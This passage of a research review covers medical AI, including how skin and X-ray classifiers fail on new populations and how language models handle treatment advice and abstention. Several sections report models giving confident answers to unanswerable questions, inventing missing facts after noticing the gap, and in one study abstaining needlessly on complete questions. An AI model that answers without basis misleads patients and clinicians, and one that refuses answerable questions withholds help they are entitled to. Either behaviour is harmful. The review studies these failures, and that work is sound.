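Later tests found similar problems on new images. In *Generalizability and usefulness of artificial intelligence for skin cancer diagnostics* (2022), Ternov, Christensen and colleagues trained networks on the contest's 25,331 images and tested them on 26,591 others. The networks misclassified 31.1% of melanomas, regardless of tumour thickness. In simulated triage, they marked 92.7% of all lesions as suspicious. Their sensitivity was 99.7%, but they cleared only 8.2% of the lesions that needed no referral, so they would have saved little work.

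*Out-of-Distribution Performance Analysis of Skin Lesion Classifiers for dermoscopic images* (2025) reports the accuracy and confidence of four networks under such shifts. The networks were trained on public images to separate malignant from other lesions, then tested on private collections. The best network had an AUC of 0.895 on familiar data. Performance dropped markedly on some private collections, especially where the patients' ages and diagnoses differed most from those in training.

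Researchers disagree about which differences matter most. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* found no association between a skin model's accuracy and patients' demographics. Errors were more common in ambiguous cases and in conditions that were rarer in the training data. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) also gives the mix of diseases more weight than skin tone, but points out that clinics with darker-skinned patients usually see different diseases too, so the two causes are hard to separate. Skin tone probably still matters for some models. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, cites work by Daneshjou and colleagues in which dermatology models did worse both on darker skin and on uncommon diseases.

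Developers who know which diseases to expect can remedy the problem with fairly little extra data and training. *Closing the AI generalisation gap* recommends adding the missing conditions to the training data, retraining only the last layer and rescaling the confidence scores. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* found that, for a model already trained on a wide range of skin images, about ten labelled examples per category recovered most of the attainable performance.

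Detecting diseases that are missing from the training data has improved slowly. Torop, Ghimire and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Approaches for Out-Of-Distribution Dermoscopic Lesion Detection*, removed two rare lesion types from the 2019 training data and tried to detect them as unfamiliar. The better of two methods reached an AUC of 0.79 on images from Vienna and 0.64 on images from Barcelona, compared with 0.99 on the standard test of telling house numbers from small colour pictures. The network's features separated Vienna images from Barcelona images with an AUC of about 0.96, so it had apparently learned much more about where an image came from than about whether its disease was new.

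*Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, with 40 known skin diseases and 158 unknown ones. The model, which links images to text, examines each picture at several scales. In training, patches from the edges of lesions stand in for unknown diseases, because they look more like a lesion than plain background does. At a threshold that accepted 95% of images of known diseases, the model also accepted 74% of images of unknown ones as known, compared with 77% for the best of eight other methods. On a smaller test, with four of the 2019 categories known and four unknown, it accepted 56% of the unknown images.

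Detectors of this kind therefore flag roughly a quarter to just under half of the skin diseases they were not trained on, while the top 2019 entries flagged about a tenth. The comparison is rough because the images and scoring differ. This is progress, but a clinic could not rely on these detectors, and *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* still treats diagnoses absent from training as a serious difficulty.

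Results can also depend on which unfamiliar images researchers choose. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* trained classifiers on skin images without ink marks or colour charts, then tested whether detectors flagged images that contained them. The Mahalanobis score had an AUC 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink, although one would expect objects that look least like a lesion to be the easiest to detect. This is probably because colour varies a lot among the training images, so the score gives colour differences little weight. The effect persisted when the researchers digitally recoloured the same charts. A developer who tested a detector only with red ink would greatly overestimate its performance.

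### Adult software on children's X-rays

*Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) tested software trained on adults by using it for the same task on X-rays of 958 children at a hospital in Freiburg. The software, from the company Lunit, looks for ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. Lunit trained it on 262,445 X-rays of adults, and its European certificate covers patients aged 14 and over. The team had a Lunit affiliation, but the company had no part in the design or analysis.

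| | Ages 2–6 | Ages 7–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 509 | 449 |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Children with a relevant finding whom the software flagged | 88.1% | 86.2% |
| Children without one whom it cleared | 74.0% | 90.3% |

The software detected about the same share of disease in both groups, but it raised many more false alarms in the younger group. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that it may have mistaken the thymus, a gland that is large in young children, for an enlarged heart or a mass.

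Raising the alarm threshold from the adult setting of 15 out of 100 to 44.5 cut the false alarm rate among children of all ages without a relevant finding from 17.7% to 7.6%. It also lowered the share of disease detected from 87.5% to 80%. The team chose the new threshold using the same children, so it would probably do a little worse on others.

The software performs even worse on younger children. Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, tested it on 2,273 X-rays of patients from birth to 18. Leaving aside heart size, which has different normal limits in infants, children aged two or under accounted for 81.5% of the errors but only a third of the X-rays. That is an error rate of about 25%, compared with 3% for older children. In one healthy four-month-old, the software marked the normal thymus as disease with a score of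 88 out of 100.

Good results on adults do not show how much worse a model will do on children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a review, describes two systems for finding lung nodules on CT scans. One found 95.5% of nodules in adults but 53.1% in children, while the other's detection rate fell from 83.9% to 68.4%. On average, the children's nodules were about half as wide as the adults'.

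Some children also had conditions that were not on the software's list. A ten-year-old in Freiburg had a history of Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, in a rib. The software highlighted the right area with a score of 73, but labelled it as consolidation, fibrosis and a nodule, which are all lung findings. A radiologist would benefit from checking the highlighted area but not from trusting the labels.

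Researchers could measure all these errors using labelled X-rays of children, and setting a new threshold removed some of them. Neither step would help when a model is used to answer a different question from the one it was built for, as in the case of the doctor choosing a steroid cream.

### Deferral on mammograms and chest X-rays

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system from Google and its research partners that decides case by case whether to use an AI's reading or a clinician's. The researchers designed it for commercial models that a hospital cannot modify. For a set of earlier cases, it needs only the model's confidence scores, the clinicians' decisions and the true outcomes. From these it estimates how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score, then defers to clinicians in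 the score range where they do better.

The main test used old mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Normally two people read each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements.

| | Women with cancer recalled | Women without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
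| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The percentages for cancer are low because they include cancers that nobody found until later. With the last setting, human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the figures in its table imply a cut of about 20%.

On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, CoDoC's deferral rule improved only three of five commercial systems. For the two most accurate, Dvijotham and colleagues gave the rule an unfair advantage by fitting it to the correct answers for the test cases, and it still brought almost no improvement. Those systems' confidence scores could not be used to identify cases where radiologists would do better.

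All the clinicians' decisions came from records, so none of the readers knew that an AI had passed them the case. Readers might perform differently if they knew, since clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment missed more treatments after an AI abstained. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as hypothetical and calls for prospective studies.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, the largest prospective study of a similar idea, with 461,818 women in Germany. Vara, which employs some of the team, made the AI. It tagged clearly unsuspicious mammograms as "normal" and showed an alert if a radiologist dismissed one that it rated highly suspicious. It gave no advice on the rest. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each chose whether to use the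 AI.

With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups differed, and the researchers corrected for this statistically.

Among mammograms that the AI tagged as normal, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where radiologists did not see the tag, they found 25 in 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomized, so this may be due to chance or to differences between the women. The tag may also have made some radiologists less careful. Radiologists in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others.

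The Swedish MASAI trial was a randomised test of AI-supported reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that reading with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Another prospective study shows that a threshold set on earlier data can fail in later use. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in London without letting its output affect care. With a threshold based on data from 2016, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team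 had to reset the threshold after about two weeks. The AI still ranked mammograms as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98, so checking its ranking alone would have missed the problem.

A simple rule can also keep a model within its scope. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study in Aberdeen, the AI left 10.4% of mammograms unread because they met its exclusion criteria. Such a rule does not need a confidence score, but it covers only the cases its maker thought to exclude.

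### The question these experiments leave out

These experiments vary the hospital, the disease, the patient's age or the person who takes over from the model. Nearly all of them keep the same kind of task, which is to identify what an image shows or decide whether a woman needs further tests. One reason is that diagnoses are much easier to check than treatment choices, since a biopsy can show whether a lesion was a melanoma.

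In PRAIM, about 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, which in some women would never cause harm. The increase in invasive cancers, 0.4 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. The study provides good evidence that radiologists found more cancers with the AI, but detection rates don't measure whether the additional women benefited from treatment.

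Researchers could vary the question even with an ordinary classifier. They could show doctors the same images and labels, ask some to name the disease and others to choose a treatment, and compare how much the labels helped each group. They would need to check the treatment answers against trials or guidelines. The experiment is easier to set up with a language model, because the researcher can keep the patient description the same and change only the question.

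## Experiments comparing diagnosis with treatment advice in language models

A language model can name a disease and recommend a drug for it in the same reply. Several teams compared the two kinds of answer in 2026. Most found treatment advice weaker than diagnosis, but part of the gap comes from how they scored the answers.

### Whether treatment advice is part of a chatbot's task

Unlike the skin classifier, a general-purpose language model has learned from treatment guidelines, so treatment advice is less obviously a task it was not built for.

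Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, argues that it is, because developers train chatbots towards a different goal from the patient's. Someone with high cholesterol who is considering a statin wants the option with the best expected result, counting both strokes avoided and side effects. With U for how good the result is for the patient, X for the patient's characteristics and T for the treatment, the aim is to

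maximise E[U | X, do(T)]

Developers first train a chatbot to imitate human text, then adjust it so that users like its answers. With S for the user's satisfaction, Q for the question and A for the answer, their aim is roughly to

maximise E[S | Q, do(A)] − λ × (distance from the imitated text)

where λ sets how closely the chatbot must keep to what it learned by imitation. This formula contains no measure of what happens to patients. If most of the training text about statins came from online complaints about side effects, the answers would tend to stress side effects. If the users who rated the answers preferred diet and exercise, the chatbot would lean that way too. Training on doctors' notes would not solve the problem, because a model that copies doctors also copies their mistakes. Developers can try out many answers on users and keep what works, but they cannot ethically do the same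 with drugs on patients.

Guidelines summarise randomised trials, so text can contain the causal evidence that hospital records lack, and a model that repeats a good guideline passes that evidence on. Weisenthal partly accepts this, and compares the chatbot to someone guessing the average blood pressure of the people in a room. Measuring everyone would be better, but the chatbot's guess may still be more accurate than a person's. Doctors also tend to rely on guidelines and rules of thumb, and a doctor who calculates expected benefit from a wrong probability may do worse than one who doesn't calculate it.

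A model's training goal does not by itself determine whether it can do a task well. Developers do not train general chatbots mainly for diagnosis or treatment advice, yet the chatbots often diagnose disease well. It also matters which tasks researchers have tested. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* that researchers have studied treatment decisions much less than diagnosis, largely because two doctors with the same patient and information may reasonably decide differently.

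A model that has learned from guidelines may still follow an outdated one. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested seven of Google's Gemini models on 630 cases based on recent revisions to BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. On average the models followed the revised advice in 70.9% of cases, and they often followed the older version instead. Putting the revised text in the prompt raised the rate by 15 percentage points.

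### How large the gap is

*CLINENV* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in the role of attending physician, using 3,509 real admissions to an American medical centre. At each stage of an admission, the model could question a simulated patient and nurse, request laboratory results and look up earlier records. It then had to submit a drug, a procedure or a list of diagnoses. The software specified how many answers to give, so the score, from 0 to 1, is roughly the average match between the model's answers and the hospital's record.

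| | GPT-5.4 | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Procedures | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Drugs | 0.10 | 0.09 |

GPT-5.4, the best of the seven models, scored 0.17 overall at stages that called for a drug or a procedure, a third of its score for diagnoses. The other six models showed a similar gap.

These figures exaggerate the difference in ability. The reference answer is whatever the treating team did, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable alternative can count as a miss. In one case, a patient had an enlarging cyst on the pancreas, severe pain and difficulty eating. Of the model and the treating team, one chose intravenous fluids and the other chose the painkiller hydromorphone. The patient could well have needed both, but the model scored zero because its choice differed from the team's.

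The scoring rules are also stricter for drugs. A drug scores zero if the model gets the action wrong, for instance by starting a drug when the team adjusted a dose. If the action is right, the exact drug scores 1, a drug from the same chemical subgroup 0.8, one from the same pharmacological class 0.6, and more distant ones 0.3 or less. Diagnoses have no such requirement, and earn partial credit when they are close to the right code in the standard classification of diseases. Procedures follow the same rule as diagnoses. GPT-5.4's gap is 0.13 between diagnoses and procedures, and 0.41 between diagnoses and drugs.

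The diagnosis questions were probably also easier. The model answered them at the end of the admission, when it could ask about the whole stay. Many of the diagnoses were long-standing conditions, such as high blood pressure or diabetes, that the simulated patient could report. But Lu and colleagues left out the easy prescriptions, those that only continued a treatment the patient was already receiving.

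Even so, the rules don't fully explain the low drug scores. GPT-5.4 chose the right action in 56% of drug decisions. If all its credit came from those decisions, they would still average only about 0.17 (0.097 / 0.56). Lu and colleagues think the models usually proposed a plausible class of drug but missed the specific one. But on their scale, a drug from the right class normally earns at least 0.6, so most of the suggested drugs cannot have been from the same class as the team's choice.

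Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, found a much smaller gap. They gave 32 models 20 invented cases of blood cancer, and the models had to request test results one at a time over three rounds. The models averaged 66.6% for diagnosis and 58.8% for treatment. They scored even lower, 43.6%, for listing other diagnoses that a doctor should consider.

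An eight-point gap does not mean much under these scoring rules. Full marks for diagnosis required the exact disease and subtype. For treatment, the grader counted only the proposed steps that best matched the reference plan. A model could list up to ten steps without penalty, or twice the number in the reference plan if that was more, so adding a useless or even dangerous drug often did not lower its score. But American and European specialists treat some of these cancers differently, so a sound plan could lose marks if the reference plan followed the other region's practice.

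The models obtained about 57% of the available results in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which contained the genetic results that the choice of treatment often depends on. In one case of relapsed leukaemia, 29 models began with a correct diagnosis and 26 of them ended with an incomplete or wrong one, mainly because they named the disease without its full genetic classification. Similarly, in the invented eczema records, mild and severe cases had the same label but benefited differently from the cream.

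Asking for more information may not help much, though. In both studies, models that obtained more information scored higher, but this could just mean that better models also ask better questions. When Lu and colleagues compared individual stages of an admission, they found almost no correlation (0.08) between how much information a model had obtained and how good its decisions were.

A fairer comparison would score both questions by the same rule and accept equivalent treatments. Bergamaschi and colleagues did this with 3,200 cases based on BMJ Best Practice, divided equally between diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications. Their four-point scale gives full marks to a clinically appropriate alternative, such as an equivalent drug from the same class. Even with this scoring, the strongest models followed the guidance in about 90% or more of diagnosis cases but did less well on tests and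 especially on treatment, where they left out therapies or safety checks. The best model scored 83.1% overall without search or supplied guidelines, which makes a threefold gap between diagnosis and treatment almost impossible. Fewer than 1% of answers contained a major error, such as a contraindicated drug or an unsafe dose.

Google's researchers tested Google's models and graded the answers with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model that scored best. It gave the same score as physicians on 89% of 200 answers, so the grading is probably reliable enough to show that a moderate gap exists.

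### How much harm the advice could do

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how dangerous models' errors are, which an average score does not show. The latest version of the study includes models from 2026. Its 100 cases were built from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9, according to whether the expected benefit outweighed the harm. An error counted as severe if a model recommended an action that all three had rated 1, or left out one that all three had rated 9. The physicians could also mark options as equivalent, so a model did not have to guess which of two suitable antibiotics they preferred.

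In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immune therapy, but wanted to continue with it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with the next infusion, with preventive drugs and closer monitoring. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one. Both models recognised the reaction as severe, so a test of diagnosis would not have distinguished them.

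The advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model's advice. Declining to answer is therefore not necessarily safer, particularly where patients wait a long time to see a specialist.

These percentages describe what could happen if a doctor treated the model's advice as complete, not rates of injury. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the model had implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might well add without prompting.

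### Triage, and what happens when the wording changes

The best evidence against a large gap comes from simpler decisions. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five models and ten physicians three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they should get a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority vote of three physicians. GPT-4o gave the correct answer 91.7% of the time, and the physicians did so 90.5% of the time. Two other models did about as well as the physicians, while DeepSeek-R1-32B and MedGemma-27B did worse. The physicians probably had a slight advantage, since their own votes helped decide the correct answers.

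All five models are well behind the best available in late 2026, so newer ones may do better still. But deciding whether a patient needs care is much easier than choosing a drug and a dose, and a model can get many of the answers right by following a rule of thumb, such as sending doubtful cases to a doctor. The models did recommend unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

Gourabathina and colleagues then rewrote the cases, changing or removing the patient's gender in some versions and making the description more emotional or more hesitant in others. With the more emotional wording, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, so the team repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same.

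| | Average change in accuracy after rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians' figure is close to zero partly because the team chose cases in which the physicians had not changed their minds. The models' losses are still a problem, because a patient who describes the same symptoms more anxiously should not get different advice for that reason alone. The two models with the largest losses had very different accuracy on the original cases, so a good score on those cases did not predict stability.

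Wu and colleagues found something similar with full treatment plans. When they changed details that specialists had judged irrelevant to the recommendations, every model's performance declined. Tools that look up medical sources before answering declined less than general-purpose models.

### Whether building for treatment helps

If models give worse treatment advice because developers trained them for other tasks, training them to give it should help. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemini model on simulated first interviews with psychiatric patients. An automated grader rewarded good questioning, diagnosis, treatment planning and safety. The team then compared the trained and untrained versions in 60 scenarios, with psychiatrists playing the patients. Other psychiatrists graded the transcripts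 without knowing which version had produced them.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Any inappropriate treatment | 20.0% | 11.7% |

The reduction in inappropriate treatment was not statistically significant. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that treatment improved less than diagnosis because it depends more on medical knowledge, and the training added no new medical texts. The model mainly learned how to interview. The trained version typically took 60 turns per conversation, compared with 8 for the untrained version, and the extra questions brought out facts that helped with the diagnosis. Psychiatrists also disagree more about treatment than about diagnosis.

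The table does not show that the model was worse at treatment than at diagnosis, because "comprehensive and appropriate" is a demanding standard. On five-point ratings of appropriateness, the untrained model did better on its management plans (3.18) than on its diagnoses (2.82). After training, the two were about equal, at 3.67 and 3.73. The evidence is stronger that training improved diagnosis more than treatment, since this was true on both measures.

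This training does not fully answer Weisenthal's objection, because the reward came from an automated grader's judgments of transcripts and did not depend on whether any patient recovered. On the same transcripts, the grader's scores also showed an improvement about twice as large, in standardised terms, as the psychiatrists' ratings did. This is a reason for some caution about other studies that rely on automated grading.

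Google first built its medical system AMIE for diagnostic conversations, and Palepu and colleagues extended it to managing disease over several visits. One part of the system talks to the patient. Another searches a library of 627 clinical guidelines, reads about six of them in full, drafts four plans and merges them into one plan with citations.

The team compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors in 100 scenarios, each with three visits by text chat. Actors played the patients, and specialists rated the plans without knowing who had written them. AMIE's plans were at least as good as the doctors' overall. At the second visit, the specialists judged its treatments appropriate in 85% of scenarios, compared with 71% for the doctors. The differences at the other two visits also favoured AMIE but were not statistically significant. AMIE's treatments followed the guidelines more often than the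 doctors' at all three visits.

This is good evidence that a language model can give sound treatment advice when its makers build and test it for that purpose. But the test suited AMIE, because the scenarios came from guidelines in the same library. The doctors could use the library too, but they could not read hundreds of pages during a consultation. The comparison also did not include a general-purpose model, so it does not show how much the special design contributed.

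Other experiments suggest that the quality of a model's answers depends a good deal on having the right guideline. When Bergamaschi and colleagues gave their best model the relevant section of BMJ Best Practice, the share of answers that followed the guidance rose from 83.1% to 96.2%. The full document helped less, and the model did worse when it had to find the document itself. In Wu and colleagues' study, medical tools that search for sources made fewer severe errors than general-purpose models.

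### Doctors who use a model to plan treatment

In practice, a model's advice usually reaches the patient through a doctor. Wu and colleagues tested this arrangement in a randomised study of 101 American physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two using ordinary references without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Their plans scored higher when they could use AI.

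The physicians with AI still scored below leading models working alone. They typically exchanged only one or two messages with GPT-5.4, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's. But the scoring rewards completeness, and a busy doctor may leave out a minor suggestion for good reason.

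Bergamaschi and colleagues had nine primary care doctors write plans, read an AI's recommendations and then revise their plans. The share of plans that followed the guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, with the largest gain in specialist cases. No comparison group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

Doctors can also follow a model when it is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects among 46 physicians who answered questions about skin disease. The researchers did not tell them that some of the model's answers or citations were incorrect. Jabbour and colleagues found the same false reliance when they showed clinicians wrong predictions about patients with respiratory failure.

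These studies all judged written answers. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a trial that used a harder test, patients' health. Researchers randomly assigned groups in primary care to work with or without an AI system. The system improved doctors' notes and treatment plans, but it did not significantly reduce the share of patients whose treatment had failed after 14 days. The benefit may have been too small for the trial to detect, or many patients may have been likely to recover under either plan.

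## Experiments on whether language models decline questions they cannot answer

A language model that usually gives sound treatment advice can still harm a patient if it answers when it has no basis for doing so. In experiments, models often answer questions that omit a fact needed to answer them, and describe pictures that nobody supplied.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame much of this on how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then has an expected score of

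0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

while declining always scores zero. Any guess with some chance of success is worth making, so a developer who keeps the version with the highest score will tend to keep one that guesses.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, one declines and the other guesses, with a 20% chance of being right each time. The model that guesses scores about 76 points to the other's 70, although it also gives about 24 false answers. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing invented facts.

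Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which does not match its own formula.) The 20% guess now has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. In the example, the guesser's total falls to 76 − 72 = 4, while the other model keeps its 70. This is Chow's rule in the form of exam marks, with t equal to 1 − d.

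Scoring explains why models keep guessing, but false answers begin earlier, when a model learns to imitate text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that closely matches the statistics of that text should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong. Xie and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate how many diseases a clinic has yet to see. A model could avoid these errors by declining to answer, but later training may discourage it from doing so. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, even when the confident answer is made up.

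The argument about incentives is convincing, though it does not show how much of today's guessing comes from test scores. The remedy also requires questions whose answers can be checked, such as someone's birthday, and nobody can check which of two creams would have worked better for a particular patient.

### Questions with no good answer

Factual questions have an answer that the model may not know. Users also ask questions that nobody could answer as written. For example, someone whose dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram might ask how much to give without stating the dog's weight.

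*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions that language models cannot answer, drawn from 20 datasets. Some lack a key fact, rest on a false premise or leave the user's intention unclear. Others depend on personal opinion, on events after the model's training or on something nobody knows. The datasets also include answerable questions, to catch models that decline too often. Abstention here includes saying "I don't know", asking for the missing fact and pointing out the false premise.

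Researchers tested 20 models and measured the share of unanswerable questions on which each one abstained. Rates ranged from nearly 100% on a set of well-known unanswered questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters doing about equally well. The main problem was too little abstention, since models seldom declined answerable questions.

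Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, were worse at abstaining than ordinary ones. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models their developers had started from. The reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the team had made questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final sentence. The models often invented the missing information. When the team let s1.1 reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems but did not abstain more often, and on one dataset it abstained less.

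This is the result to expect if Kalai and colleagues are right, because developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. A check on Tülu, a family of models with a published version from each stage of training, supports this explanation, since abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Still, the comparison covers only two reasoning models, both from early 2025, and results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The grades also came from a small language model, and they matched human labels 88% of the time.

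The easiest remedy is to add an instruction describing the situations that call for abstention. When Kirichenko and colleagues did this, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, with little increase in needless refusals. They doubt that it makes models any better at reasoning about what they don't know.

### Adding an option to abstain

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on MedAbstain, a set of about 2,000 multiple-choice medical exam questions, each in four versions. The question is either complete or missing its most important clue, and it comes with or without "abstain" as one of the answers. GPT-4.1-mini chose and deleted the clues.

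The table shows results for two models on one of the two question banks, when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave no worked examples.

| | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete question, no option: right | 55% | 46% |
| Complete question, with option: right | 55% | 25% |
| Complete question, with option: abstained | 2% | 56% |
| Clue deleted, no option: right | 44% | 35% |
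| Clue deleted, with option: right | 41% | 15% |
| Clue deleted, with option: abstained | 8% | 66% |

Offering the option to abstain changed Qwen2.5-7B's behaviour far more than deleting the clue did. The model abstained on more than half of the complete questions, and its share of right answers fell by 21 percentage points, so many of those abstentions were needless. Phi-4 almost never abstained, even when the clue was deleted. Deleting the clue raised both models' abstention rates by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

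Human annotators checked Qwen models' answers to a sample of 49 questions with deleted clues. They judged that a clinician should abstain in 38 cases. The models abstained in 5 of those and in 2 of the other 11. The prompt may have discouraged abstention, since it told models that one option was correct and asked them to "make your best effort".

Machcha and colleagues also report that the option to abstain made models more uncertain, as measured by the size of conformal prediction sets. This finding is weaker, because a set can grow just because there is one more option to include. In one setting, GPT-4.1-nano's average set grew from 5.71 answers to 6.71, an increase of exactly the one option the researchers had added. The tables also list an abstention rate of zero for every GPT model, even in the versions with no option to abstain, so those zeros may not be real measurements.

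### Answering despite a recognised gap

A model that answers an unanswerable question may have failed to recognise that information was missing, or it may have recognised this and answered anyway. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, distinguished these cases by checking the reasoning separately from the final answer. In one of their problems, the model has to calculate the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The call costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem omits the price of the first sixteen. A typical reasoning model points this out within a few sentences, then assumes a price and returns an exact total.

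One study tested small Qwen3 models on 744 questions, 404 of them unanswerable. In its reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model identified what was missing in nearly four out of five unanswerable cases. After identifying the gap, it still gave an unsupported answer 42.7% of the time.

Their training method uses two copies of the same model. The teacher copy gets an extra instruction to answer if the question is answerable and otherwise abstain. The student copy gets only the question. As the student writes, the method compares the two copies' probabilities for each next piece of text, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

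D = sum over possible next pieces v of P_student(v) × log[P_student(v) / P_teacher(v)]

Suppose that when the student reaches the step that needs the payphone problem's missing price, it has a 90% chance of assuming a price and a 10% chance of stopping. The teacher has a 20% chance of assuming a price and an 80% chance of stopping. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Training adjusts the student to reduce the divergence towards zero, so that it behaves as if it had received the instruction. Li and Gu trained the model this way for ten rounds on the payphone problem alone, without telling it that the problem was unanswerable.

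| Qwen3-4B | Original | With instruction | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions declined | 47.0% | 74.8% | 86.1% |
| Answerable questions right | 90.6% | 90.3% | 87.1% |
| Answerable questions declined | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3.2% |

After training, the model still answered in 4.5% of the cases where its reasoning had identified missing information. Abstention also improved on questions in history and graduate-level science. When Li and Gu restored the missing price to the payphone problem and trained on that version, abstention did not improve, so the gains depended on the missing information.

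A simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity separated answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training, with an AUC of about 0.96. The training therefore seems to have changed how the model responded to unanswerable questions rather than its ability to detect them.

The benefit depends on the model. The trained 1.7-billion-parameter model declined 64.1% of unanswerable questions, while the original declined 69.6% when instructed to abstain. Li and Gu tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and they warn that longer training leads to more refusals of difficult science questions. The method also requires a model that already responds to an instruction to abstain. If the model's reasoning shows no sign of a gap, as when it recommends a cream without any doubt, the training may not help.

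### Confidence and agreement

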